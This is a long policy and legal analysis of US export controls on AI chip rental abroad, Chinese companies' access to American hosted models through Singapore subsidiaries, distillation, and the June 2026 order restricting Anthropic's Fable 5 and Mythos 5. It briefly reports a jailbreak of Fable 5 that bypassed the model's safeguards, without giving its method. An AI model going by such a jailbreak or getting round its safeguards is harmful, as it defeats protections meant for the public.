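The third operator received 2,000 H100s in 2025 for a Malaysian bank. In March 2027 the bank leaves, and a company from Shenzhen wants 1,000 of the chips, which total 15.8 million TPP. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer and requires the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get the licence. The original supplier has done nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect the change.

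The operator could not avoid the licence requirement by selling the servers first. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies whether or not the current holder of the chips took part in the original transaction. If the operator sold the data centre to another Malaysian company, the sale would need a licence because it is a transfer within Malaysia, and the new owner would need another before serving the company from Shenzhen.

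A takeover is a harder case. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents the 1,000 chips, and a Chinese company buys the start-up halfway through the contract. The customer's ultimate parent is now in China, so the data centre's operator is supplying a Chinese-headquartered group, even though it has changed nothing itself. Read literally, the rule requires the operator to have a licence from the day of the takeover, provided it knows about the new parent. A careful operator would require customers to give advance notice of a change of ownership and would reserve the right to suspend service.

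### Whether earlier rentals were legal

The claims Morrison Foerster calls contestable are about data centres that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely before the rule. These claims matter because such companies were probably renting hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents by spring 2026.

Part of the dispute is probably about the meaning of "for". BIS states that, even without the new control, supplying advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country requires a licence. It used the same words in its guidance of May 2026. If the phrase only means that a Chinese company may not buy or receive the chips, it does not apply to rentals. A broader reading could also cover chips that a Malaysian operator buys for a Chinese customer to use. On that reading, the supplier of the 36,000 chips would have needed a licence all along, because the operator acquired them for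 ByteDance.

The broad reading conflicts with BIS's 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions, which treated remote computing as a service outside the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from them that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places to which exporting the chips would need a licence.

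BIS's other statements do not fit the broad reading well either. Its May 2025 warning about sales to foreign cloud operators concerned only models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and would have been largely pointless if every sale for a Chinese customer's use already needed a licence. In the remote access rule itself, BIS calls its restrictions "new" and gives existing providers 90 days to get a licence, which would be strange if those providers had been breaking the law for years. BIS could reply that the 90 days apply to future service and do not excuse past violations.

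BIS's case looks weak against an operator that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese company. It is stronger where a Chinese company chose the hardware, committed to the whole cluster before the operator ordered it, and reserved it for most of its useful life. BIS could then argue that the customer was the real end user and the operator little more than its purchasing agent, which would bring the sale under the 2023 headquarters test. The 2009 opinion did not address such an arrangement. Still, the operator kept possession of the chips and ran them, and nothing in the EAR indicated that a long contract would make the customer the end user.

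The dispute also affects people other than the suppliers and operators. If the original sale was unlawful, General Prohibition 10 could apply to anyone who knowingly services, finances or buys the chips afterwards. BIS's May 2026 allowance for bona fide operators gives some protection. But as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* describes it, the allowance covers operators but not lenders, and it is doubtful that "ongoing use" of the chips includes taking on a new Chinese customer.

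### What remains outside the rule or unclear

#### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in Virginia, despite the phrase "wherever located". A domestic sale is still not an export, and a shipment from a factory in Taiwan to Virginia is not a reexport, because a reexport has to go to another *foreign* country. A Chinese company can therefore still rent 10,000 H100s in the United States without anyone needing a BIS licence.

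#### How to count a customer's usage

TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. A customer that rents 757 H100s for a year stays below the threshold and gets 6.6 million chip-hours, while one that rents 758 for an hour exceeds it but gets only 758 chip-hours.

An average would be the obvious remedy, but it is unclear whether an operator should use that, the peak or the capacity in the contract. Suppose a Chinese developer gets 1,600 H100s for ten hours every night, while local customers use them during the day. Its peak is 25.3 million TPP, and its average over 24 hours is 10.6 million.

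BIS also hasn't made clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. It refers in one place to "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately, and in another to "companies", which suggests adding them up. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre, each is at 4.7 million TPP but their total is 14.2 million. Counting them separately favours the operator, but counting them together fits BIS's concern about data centres that serve China on a large scale, and a cautious operator would do that until BIS explains.

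Whichever way BIS counts, a customer can still spread its work over unconnected operators. The developer described earlier, with 400 H100s from each of six competitors, would have a total of 38 million TPP without anyone needing a section 744.24 licence. The sites might become "linked" if the developer connected them with its own software, but the operators would not necessarily know, and a licence requirement that depends on their knowledge would be hard to apply. Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for comments to BIS.

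#### Chips already installed

BIS can plausibly argue that an operator transfers its chips when it first turns them over to a large Chinese customer. The argument is weaker if the customer was already using the chips when the rule took effect. An operator that keeps serving the same company with the same chips has not shipped anything or changed their use since then, so it is hard to identify a transfer that needs a licence.

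That may explain the wording of the 90-day provision. BIS threatens operators who miss the deadline with future export restrictions, but does not plainly say that continuing the old service is itself a violation. An operator could perhaps ignore the deadline without breaking the law, but might then be unable to buy more American chips.

Contract renewals fall between the two cases. If a Chinese customer's contract ends in 2028 and the customer signs another for the same chips, the use is the same, but the operator has made a new decision to provide access. BIS would probably expect a licence.

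#### Enforcement against foreign operators

A wilful violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. Nvidia and Dell have more to fear from these penalties than a Malaysian company with no staff or property in the United States. BIS also has no power to search a data hall in Johor or demand its customer records. It needs the operator's consent or the host government's help. Singapore has offered help but has not agreed to enforce American controls itself.

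BIS can influence foreign companies more by threatening their future supplies than by fining them. It says it may put foreign persons involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. Either would be very damaging to a cloud company that plans to buy each new generation of Nvidia chips. The threat matters much less to an operator that has bought all the chips it needs for one Chinese customer's seven-year contract. That operator would still need spare parts, software updates and a bank willing to lend to it, but it might decide it could manage under those restrictions.

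BIS also puts pressure on governments. It says Commerce will monitor which countries tolerate evasion of the rule, and that those countries could face import restrictions, further chip licensing and a lower standing in the US export-control system. A threat to restrict Malaysia's exports would probably influence its government more than a fine on one operator. However, BIS would first have to detect the evasion, and a Chinese customer buying through a Singapore reseller looks much like any other customer unless someone checks who owns it.

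## Access to American AI models through Singapore subsidiaries

The remote access rule concerns chips, but a Chinese company can also pay an American developer to use a finished model. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were selling such access to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, both American companies confirmed the sales, which were legal.

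### What the customer gets and what the provider can see

A company that buys access to a hosted model can start within minutes, unlike one that rents chips. The buyer usually pays for each token (a word or part of a word) of input and output. It can build a shopping assistant on the model or give the model to its programmers as a coding tool. It can also learn a good deal about how the model behaves, but not how the developer trained it.

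| | GPU rental | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer receives | Use of the chips, and any files its programs produce | Text, code or images in answer to its requests |
| What it can build | Its own model | Products that depend on the provider's model |
| What the provider can normally see | The account and how busy the chips are | The account, the requests and the answers |
| What the customer keeps if the service ends | The trained model | The saved answers |

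The provider of a hosted model may notice that one account is sending an unusual number of requests, but it can't see how the customer uses the answers. A corporate account in Singapore may also serve colleagues in Shenzhen, whose requests look much the same as those from Singapore. A model's developer may see much less when customers reach the model through another company's cloud.

### The sales to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

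OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it does not let people in mainland China use its models directly. Elsewhere it accepts some Chinese-owned customers, provided it can apply its safeguards and monitor their use. It believes nationality alone should not decide whether it accepts a customer. Google said its AI services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. It added that sophisticated users can get around geographical limits, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond.

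News reports called the three parent companies "blacklisted" because they are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which does not restrict what they may buy. The Next Web adds that a Singapore subsidiary can sign contracts that its parent in Hangzhou cannot. That is true of OpenAI's contracts because of OpenAI's own policy. US export controls did not generally stop OpenAI from answering requests from Hangzhou.

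It is unclear how much the subsidiaries bought, which models they used, or where their users were. The description in the news reports fits both a subsidiary that runs a shopping assistant for customers in Southeast Asia and one that passes the models' answers to its parent's AI researchers, though these are very different buyers.

OpenAI had already suspended API access for users affiliated with one of these customers, Alibaba, in June 2026. It suspected them of training a rival model on its outputs and reported them to the US government. It disclosed this only after the *Financial Times* contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. The suspension gives some support to OpenAI's view that it can sell to Chinese-owned companies and watch for misuse, although OpenAI could not take back the outputs it had already sent.

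### What the providers' terms allow

The main American providers treat Chinese-owned customers differently:

| Provider | Where the customer may be | Chinese-owned customers outside China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only in countries on its list, which omits China | Allows some |
| Google | In markets where it offers the service, including Singapore and Hong Kong | Allows some |
| Anthropic | Only in regions it supports, which exclude China | Bans them if Chinese companies own more than 50% |
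| Microsoft | Depends on the model | No formal public ban by September 2025; unclear since |
| Amazon | Depends on the model | No formal public ban by September 2025; unclear since |

OpenAI may block or suspend anyone who uses its API, or offers access to it, outside the countries listed in its *Supported countries and territories*. It also blocks customers who use payment methods from unsupported countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. A Singapore subsidiary could therefore lose its account by paying with its parent company's Chinese card, although Chinese ownership alone would not disqualify it.

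Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added an ownership test to its regional sales restrictions in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The restrictions now cover any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, such as China, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate.

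Anthropic's rule is similar to the headquarters test for chips, but the two can give different results. A Kuala Lumpur joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned does not meet Anthropic's ownership threshold, though Anthropic could still refuse it under its broader wording about control. That wording could also cover a Singapore start-up whose only shareholder lives in Shanghai, while the headquarters test probably would not.

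The September 2025 entries for Microsoft and Amazon are inferred from a comment by Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in AI and has long worked in China. He told RTÉ that Anthropic was the first major US AI company to impose a formal public ban of this kind. The ban also applies when a customer gets Claude through a cloud provider, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. A company like Amazon may therefore have to refuse Claude to a Chinese-owned customer while remaining free to sell it other models.

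#### Contract terms and their limits

These are terms of private contracts. A customer that breaks them may lose its account but does not violate the EAR by doing so, and a provider can relax them without asking BIS. Providers can also change them quickly. In March 2024, Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud restricted customers by country. Eighteen months later, Anthropic was restricting customers by ownership, though no US law had required the change.

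Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company can ask customers to verify their identity and can suspend them if it reasonably believes they are breaking the rules. It can also change most terms, or end a contract for any reason, on 30 days' notice.

Anthropic's right to compensation is much weaker. The terms limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If a subsidiary spent $2 million on Claude in a year and used the answers to train a competing model, Anthropic could apparently recover no more than $2 million for breach of contract, however valuable the new model was. Anthropic could still seek an order requiring the customer to stop, and the limit might not apply to a fraud claim, because California law generally does not let people exclude liability for their own fraud.

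The ban has also been difficult to enforce. In July 2026, people familiar with the matter said that Chinese companies including Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, had used Claude despite the ban, through overseas subsidiaries and cloud providers. Ant had given employees corporate accounts through its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Anthropic announced measures to close these routes.

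### Distillation

Distillation is training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many requests, saves its answers, and trains the student to give similar ones. If *x* is a request, *y* is the teacher's answer and *p* is the probability that the student would give that answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

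added up over all the saved examples. The developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, so hosted access is enough. Distillation is a standard technique, and many companies use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

Distillation mostly improves the student model at the kinds of task in the examples, rather than copying the teacher. The developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, so hosted models and rented chips complement each other. A Chinese company could buy an American model's answers through a Singapore subsidiary and use them to train its own model on rented chips in Johor.

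Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. In June 2026 it also told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. That would be plenty for distillation, since it is about 36 times the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek said in early 2025 it had used to train several small models. Most of those examples came from DeepSeek's own larger model, R1.

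But the volume alone does not prove distillation. It averages about 1,150 interactions per account, which a programmer using a coding tool could reach in a few weeks. Tens of thousands of employees who wanted to use Claude but whose employer was not allowed to buy it might produce similar totals. The content of the requests would be better evidence, since someone collecting training data tends to ask systematically across many subjects. Anthropic can see that content but outsiders cannot, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from learning from its models.

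Alibaba has not commented on Anthropic's allegations. It has asked a US court to remove it from the 1260H list, calling the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious", but that case concerns its alleged military links.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government used export controls to directly restrict access to two hosted Anthropic models, Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, and Fable 5, a public version with additional safeguards. The law firm HSF Kramer says this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

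On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Commerce acted after an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

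The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The order treated Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary the same way as a Canadian law firm.

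Commerce eased the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and to restore access for its own foreign staff (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had negotiated instead of going to court, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June over its loss of access. Lifting the controls may leave the court with little to decide.

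Some reports on the Singapore sales in July still described Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as restricted under current US rules, which is hard to reconcile with the withdrawal of restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but this request was not a licence requirement.

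### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The legality of the June order, and of any similar order against the Singapore sales, depends on whether an American company exports something when its server processes a foreign customer's request. The government could argue that the company exports the model's weights, the model's answers, or access to the model.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest of these to fit into export law, because they are the technology. But the weights stay on the provider's servers when a customer uses an API, so a control on them would affect a developer's foreign engineers, who may work with the weights directly, but not Alibaba's subsidiary.

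The argument about answers is stronger. The EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model gives a customer in Singapore detailed instructions for making controlled equipment, the provider may be exporting technology, just as an engineer would by emailing the same instructions. This argument needs no new definition of an export, but most answers contain no such instructions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce's letter named the models but not any controlled items that their answers might help someone make. To justify blocking every request, the government would have to show that the provider's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

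The argument that access itself is an export relies mostly on distillation. If a customer can reproduce many of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, selling access might amount to gradually transferring the model. Harvard Law Review counters with BIS's 2016 statement that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It also compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the compiled version, but giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export.

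The comparison with compiled programs helps foreign users inside the United States more than a Singapore subsidiary, because sending a compiled program abroad is an ordinary export of software. The subsidiary has a simpler defence: the provider sends it no program. BIS's advisory opinions on hosted software support this defence, provided the customer also receives no licence key or controlled technology, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

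Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have used the EAR's exception for published software, since so many people used Fable. This argument fits poorly with the others, because if users never receive the software, the developer has not published it to them either.

The government's choice of legal authority was also a problem. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and section 744.22 of the EAR, which covers military-intelligence uses and users connected with certain countries. Section 744.22 is an odd basis for excluding every foreigner. It would fit a letter about one Chinese subsidiary with known links to military intelligence much better, though whether anything was exported would still be in question.

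Section 744.6, on the activities of US persons, might avoid that question because it covers support for military intelligence even when nobody exports an item. OpenAI and Google are US persons. But BIS would need grounds to think that the subsidiary's use of their models helped military intelligence, and an ordinary shopping assistant would not provide them.

The Treasury might also be able to restrict access through sanctions under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute it already uses to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. However, IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is an even weaker legal basis than the EAR.

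Under the EAR's current wording, selling ordinary answers to a Singapore subsidiary is probably not an export that needs a licence. A provider may still obey an order that it could challenge, as Anthropic did in June. A company that depends on good relations with the government might well do the same if BIS told it to stop serving Alibaba.

### Whether the remote access rule covers hosted models

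Section 744.24 controls the supply of chips to data centres abroad. A provider therefore does not need a licence under it just to answer a request, and the section does not cover models hosted in Virginia. It is harder to apply to a data centre in Singapore or Johor that runs a hosted model for Chinese-owned customers. Anyone shipping chips to that data centre needs a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security would regard those customers as having "direct or indirect access" to a large enough amount of computing power.

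One can reasonably argue that it would, because the word "indirect" is broad and BIS says it is concerned about computing power for "training or running" advanced models. Running a model includes using it to answer requests.

The rule probably does not cover ordinary API access. BIS says it wants to limit these companies' ability to use large volumes of advanced chips remotely, and its press release refers to remote access to chips and servers. An API customer cannot choose what program the chips run. Regulating every overseas sale of a model's answers would be a major change, and BIS would probably have said so if it had meant to do that.

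Some products fall between renting chips and sending occasional requests to a hosted model. A customer may reserve a fixed amount of a provider's capacity to run a hosted model, or use the provider's chips to fine-tune one on the customer's own data. Fine-tuning is the closer of the two to renting chips, because the customer pays for training.

#### How much use would reach the threshold

Even if API access counts, a customer would have to use a great deal of it to exceed 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 758 H100s. DeepSeek published figures in early 2025 that allow a rough estimate. Over 24 hours it used an average of about 1,814 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as H100s, to produce 168 billion tokens of answers. In proportion, 758 chips would produce

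168 billion × 758 ÷ 1,814 ≈ 70 billion tokens a day

A larger model would produce fewer tokens per chip, so the threshold, measured in tokens, would be lower for the most advanced American models. Only a very large customer would reach it in either case.

Distillation needs far fewer chips. If the 28.8 million interactions that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens of answers each, they produced 28.8 billion tokens. About ten H800s could generate that many in a month, at 0.96 billion tokens a day. A model ten times as demanding would need about 100 chips, still well below 758. A threshold designed for rented chips would therefore miss distillation, the use of hosted models that most worries their developers.

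#### The end of the control on model weights

BIS has removed the classification for model weights, which Morrison Foerster identify as 4E091. This did not affect the Singapore subsidiaries' API access, because the classification had never covered a model's ordinary answers, but it eliminated the clearest legal basis for stopping a developer from sending them the weights. Unless another control applied, a developer could now probably send closed weights to a subsidiary without a licence. American developers have strong commercial reasons not to do this, but if one did, BIS would no longer have a specific control to rely on.

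### Proposals to control access to models

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the US government to bar Chinese-headquartered companies from using the most advanced models anywhere. That would extend the headquarters test from chips to models. Anthropic has also lobbied for broader export controls on AI software. OpenAI says access should depend on more than nationality. The disagreement is partly about whether a provider can detect misuse in time. OpenAI detected suspected distillation by Alibaba-linked users, but only after selling them access, which gives both sides some support.

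The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the clearest authority, since it appears to cover hosted models as well as rented chips. If the Secretary of Commerce found the risk serious enough, BIS could then require a licence before a Singapore subsidiary used a model on a server in Virginia. The narrower Senate version would probably not allow this.

Other proposals in 2026 dealt more with dangerous models in general than with Chinese customers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before developers release certain advanced models, and ruled out mandatory licensing. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should be able to block models found unacceptably dangerous in outside testing. After the order on Anthropic's models, Rozenshtein called on Congress to set standards and a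 proper procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off. BIS does not appear to have proposed a general licence requirement for access to hosted models since then.

Any headquarters test for models would require providers to know who owns their customers. Providers can ask corporate customers for ownership documents, as banks do, but many people sign up individually with little more than an email address and a payment card. HSF Kramer reports that during the June dispute Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That information would not show that a Singaporean user works for a company whose parent is in Hangzhou.

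## The arguments for and against restricting rented computing power

Supporters of the remote access rule usually describe chip rental as a loophole. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But the US government could also remove the inconsistency by letting Chinese companies buy the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, favours something close to that. He wants the US to keep selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies so that they depend more on American technology, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

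The case for restricting rental therefore needs four premises:

1. Advanced computing power adds materially to China's military or frontier AI capability.
2. Chinese companies get a significant share of that computing power by renting it.
3. Restricting rental would reduce the total they can use.
4. The benefit of that reduction exceeds its cost.

### What a restriction could achieve

BIS has relied on the first premise since 2022. Tan adds that the Pentagon uses the same chips in automated targeting projects. The evidence is better for frontier AI than for military use. TechSpot reports that China's leading developers still depend heavily on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. The named renters are all commercial companies, and INF Tech used its chips for financial and scientific AI. A military agency that only wanted to adapt an existing model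 could probably do so with fewer than the 758 H100s that trigger the rule. Supporters of restrictions can reply that many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an army can use what a commercial company has trained. On that view, frontier training is the main thing to restrict, even if the main worry is military use.

Mike Lawler, the House sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. ChinaTalk's central estimates put remote access at about 36% of Chinese companies' computing power, although a quarter or a half is also plausible. Tan reports the objection that individual renters, such as INF Tech, may be too small to matter. That objection now looks weak, because the cluster Aolani planned for ByteDance was about 16 times larger than INF Tech's.

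The third premise is less certain, because a company that loses a rented cluster will look for other chips. The effect on China's total computing power is roughly

reduction = rented share × part the restriction reaches × (1 − part replaced)

The November rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, clusters below the threshold or commercial recommender systems. Companies may replace some of the computing power they lose with Chinese chips, smuggled chips or new rentals in Virginia. The table starts from ChinaTalk's 36% figure, but the other inputs are invented. The last column assumes that China's total computing power would otherwise double every year, so a given percentage cut always causes the same delay.

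| Part of rented power reached | Part replaced | Reduction in China's total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 36% | Nearly 8 months |
| 70% | Half | 12.6% | About 10 weeks |
| Half | 80% | 3.6% | Under 3 weeks |

The same rule could have a large effect or almost none, depending on how easily Chinese companies find substitutes. Tan describes a severe near-term shortage of Chinese AI chips for export, which suggests that domestic chips can't yet replace much rented computing power. Renting computing power in the United States is the easier substitute.

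Most of the policy dispute is about the fourth premise. Tan's proponents argue that, besides improving security, slowing Chinese progress would protect the billions of dollars that American developers have invested in their models. The Institute for Security and Technology sees trade-offs between national security, competitiveness, innovation and credibility. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that bills such as the Remote Access Security Act would probably hold back adversaries but also limit AI development in the United States.

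### The value of leaving rental open

Renting computing power to Chinese developers may give the US government some insight into what they are doing. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. He calls the value of this intelligence an open question.

It would also come mostly from the wrong data centres, because most of the named rentals in Southeast Asia are with Asian operators. The argument for leaving rental open is therefore stronger in Virginia than in Johor.

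Tan also argues that the US can use this leverage only once. Cutting off rented chips in a crisis would hurt Chinese developers most if they still depended on those chips, while restricting access early would give them time to find substitutes.

If the US waits to restrict access, Chinese developers will keep the models they train in the meantime, even after a later cut-off. US leverage is also weakening, because Beijing increasingly requires Chinese technology companies to use homegrown chips. And the US can't switch off servers in Johor without the operators' cooperation.

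"Only once" is probably an exaggeration, because BIS reviews applications under the new rule case by case. It can approve one cluster, refuse the next and trade approvals for concessions. Tan gives an example of such a trade, in which Washington secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending an expansion of its export controls. He thinks even an unused power to restrict cloud access could help in negotiations.

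### Whether customers would turn to Chinese chips

Restricting rentals could speed up the growth of China's own chip industry by sending it customers such as ByteDance. Nvidia contends that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. This argument supports renting chips more than selling them, because a developer that rents Nvidia chips becomes just as used to them but has none to keep if the supply stops.

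Nvidia also has a large commercial interest in whether rentals are restricted. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year, according to TechSpot. That figure includes some revenue from Taiwan and China, so it does not measure what Chinese rentals are worth to the company.

Beijing was already promoting domestic chips before the rule, and Tan reports that it was considering its own limits on chip imports. A restriction would add to that push, though perhaps not by much in the short run. If Chinese chips are already scarce, a new order from ByteDance mostly takes chips away from another buyer. Over five or ten years, the extra demand could pay for more factories and better designs, so the objection that restriction helps Chinese chipmakers is much stronger over that period. Supporters of restriction reply that continued access over those years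 would let Chinese developers catch up with American models and perhaps undercut them on price.

Tan warns that the cost of vetting customers could also push foreign-owned data centres outside China towards Chinese chips, and that countries that give up American chips may give up American technical standards too. He cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's colocation market will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

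There is little sign so far of a switch to Chinese suppliers. Singapore responded to the rule by seeking continued access to American technology, and Malaysia told its operators to comply. The licence requirement for shipments to five countries is the most likely to change this, because it also affects buyers with no Chinese customers. A Malaysian university that waits months for a US licence has a good reason to consider a Chinese supplier once one has chips to sell.

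### Whether anyone can check the customers

Restricting Chinese customers requires identifying them. Customers can split their work, disguise their location or, as Tan points out, hide their owners behind shell companies. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, cloud companies will need closer due diligence, customer verification and records of individual transactions, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026). AsiaOne reports that Malaysia's trade minister already expects US authorities to want more checks under the November rule on transactions involving customers from outside the United States.

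Hiding a customer's owner gets harder as the cluster gets bigger. A shell company with a plausible website can probably rent eight servers, but no operator will order 500 racks for a customer it doesn't know. The operator's bank will also want to know who has promised to pay for them. Ownership checks should therefore work fairly well for the large clusters that matter most to frontier training.

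Checking what customers do with the chips is difficult at any scale, and an operator has little incentive to scrutinize a customer that provides most of its revenue.

BIS is also short of staff, so Tan expects cloud providers to do most of the vetting. A threshold reduces the work because only large customers need attention. But in November BIS gave up part of that advantage by also requiring licences for shipments of any size to the five countries. Reviewing one server for a university leaves officials less time to review a cluster of 5,000 chips.

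Cloud providers complained about the licensing process within a week of the rule taking effect. An executive at one of them told the *Financial Times*, "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," and added that nobody knew how to apply for the licence.

### Retaliation from Beijing

After BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in 2025, China's commerce ministry retaliated with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. Tan notes that high American tariffs were part of the reason, so the episode doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a chip rule alone. But Beijing has the means to retaliate, because China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the American defence industry depends.

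Beijing objected to the remote access rule the day after BIS announced it. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the US was applying its laws to other countries' business (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Both ministries said the US had gone against what the two sides had agreed. The warnings came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so they may have been partly a negotiating position.

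Neither ministry's statement named a specific measure. The rule took effect two days later, which arguably met the commerce ministry's condition for acting.

The risk of retaliation doesn't rule out every restriction. If Washington gave way each time Beijing made a threat, it would soon have few controls left. But the benefit of a restriction has to be large enough to justify the risk. Delaying Chinese developers by eight months might be worth a dispute over magnets, but delaying them by three weeks almost certainly would not be.

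### Three designs for a restriction

The US could ban Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, restrict only large rentals, or allow all rentals and require operators to report them.

| Design | Cost | Coverage | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by nationality | High, because providers must check every customer and lose all their Chinese business | Every Chinese-headquartered customer that providers can identify, however small | Who ultimately owns each customer |
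| Compute threshold with customer checks | Moderate, because small customers need little checking | Large clusters, but not customers who split their work | Who owns the large customers, and how many chips each one uses |
| Open access with reporting | Low | Blocks no rentals, but can reveal one customer's total across operators | Whether the reports are complete and true |

BIS combined the first two designs in its November rule.

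Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s and 50 customers. Under a ban by nationality, it would have to establish who owns all 50. With a threshold of 758 H100s per customer, at most 13 customers could reach the limit at once, so the operator could concentrate on those. With a threshold of 5,000, at most two could reach it.

A higher threshold is cheaper to administer but easier to get around. Finishing a frontier training run in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s. A developer that stayed just below the current threshold at each operator would have to rent from 43 operators to get that many. If the threshold were 5,000 H100s, it would need only seven. Inference is much easier to split up this way than training, so a threshold restricts training more effectively.

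Tan suggests that BIS could examine licence applications only for clusters larger than frontier training requires. Cloud providers would strictly check companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and any customer exceeding a certain level of computing power would be audited. This would need far fewer officials than the November rule, but it would not cover clusters the size of INF Tech's or much of inference.

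A ban by nationality has the widest coverage in principle. It would also affect Chinese companies that use cloud services for streaming or storage, unless it applied only to advanced chips, as Tan suggests it might. He also considers barring all foreign customers, so that providers would not have to distinguish Chinese companies from other foreign ones. But this would cost American providers a lot of revenue and anger allied governments, so the US government seems unlikely to choose it.

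Reporting is the weakest of the three as a restriction, since a Chinese developer could still rent as much as it liked, but it is the only one that would let BIS add up what a customer rents from different operators. BIS could also compare the number of chips an operator reports with the number Nvidia sold it. Adding compulsory reports to a threshold would address much of the problem of customers splitting their rentals among operators to stay under it, with only a modest added burden. But BIS would need those reports from foreign operators, and reporting under the proposed Cloud Security Act would be voluntary.

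### What happened around the November 2026 rule

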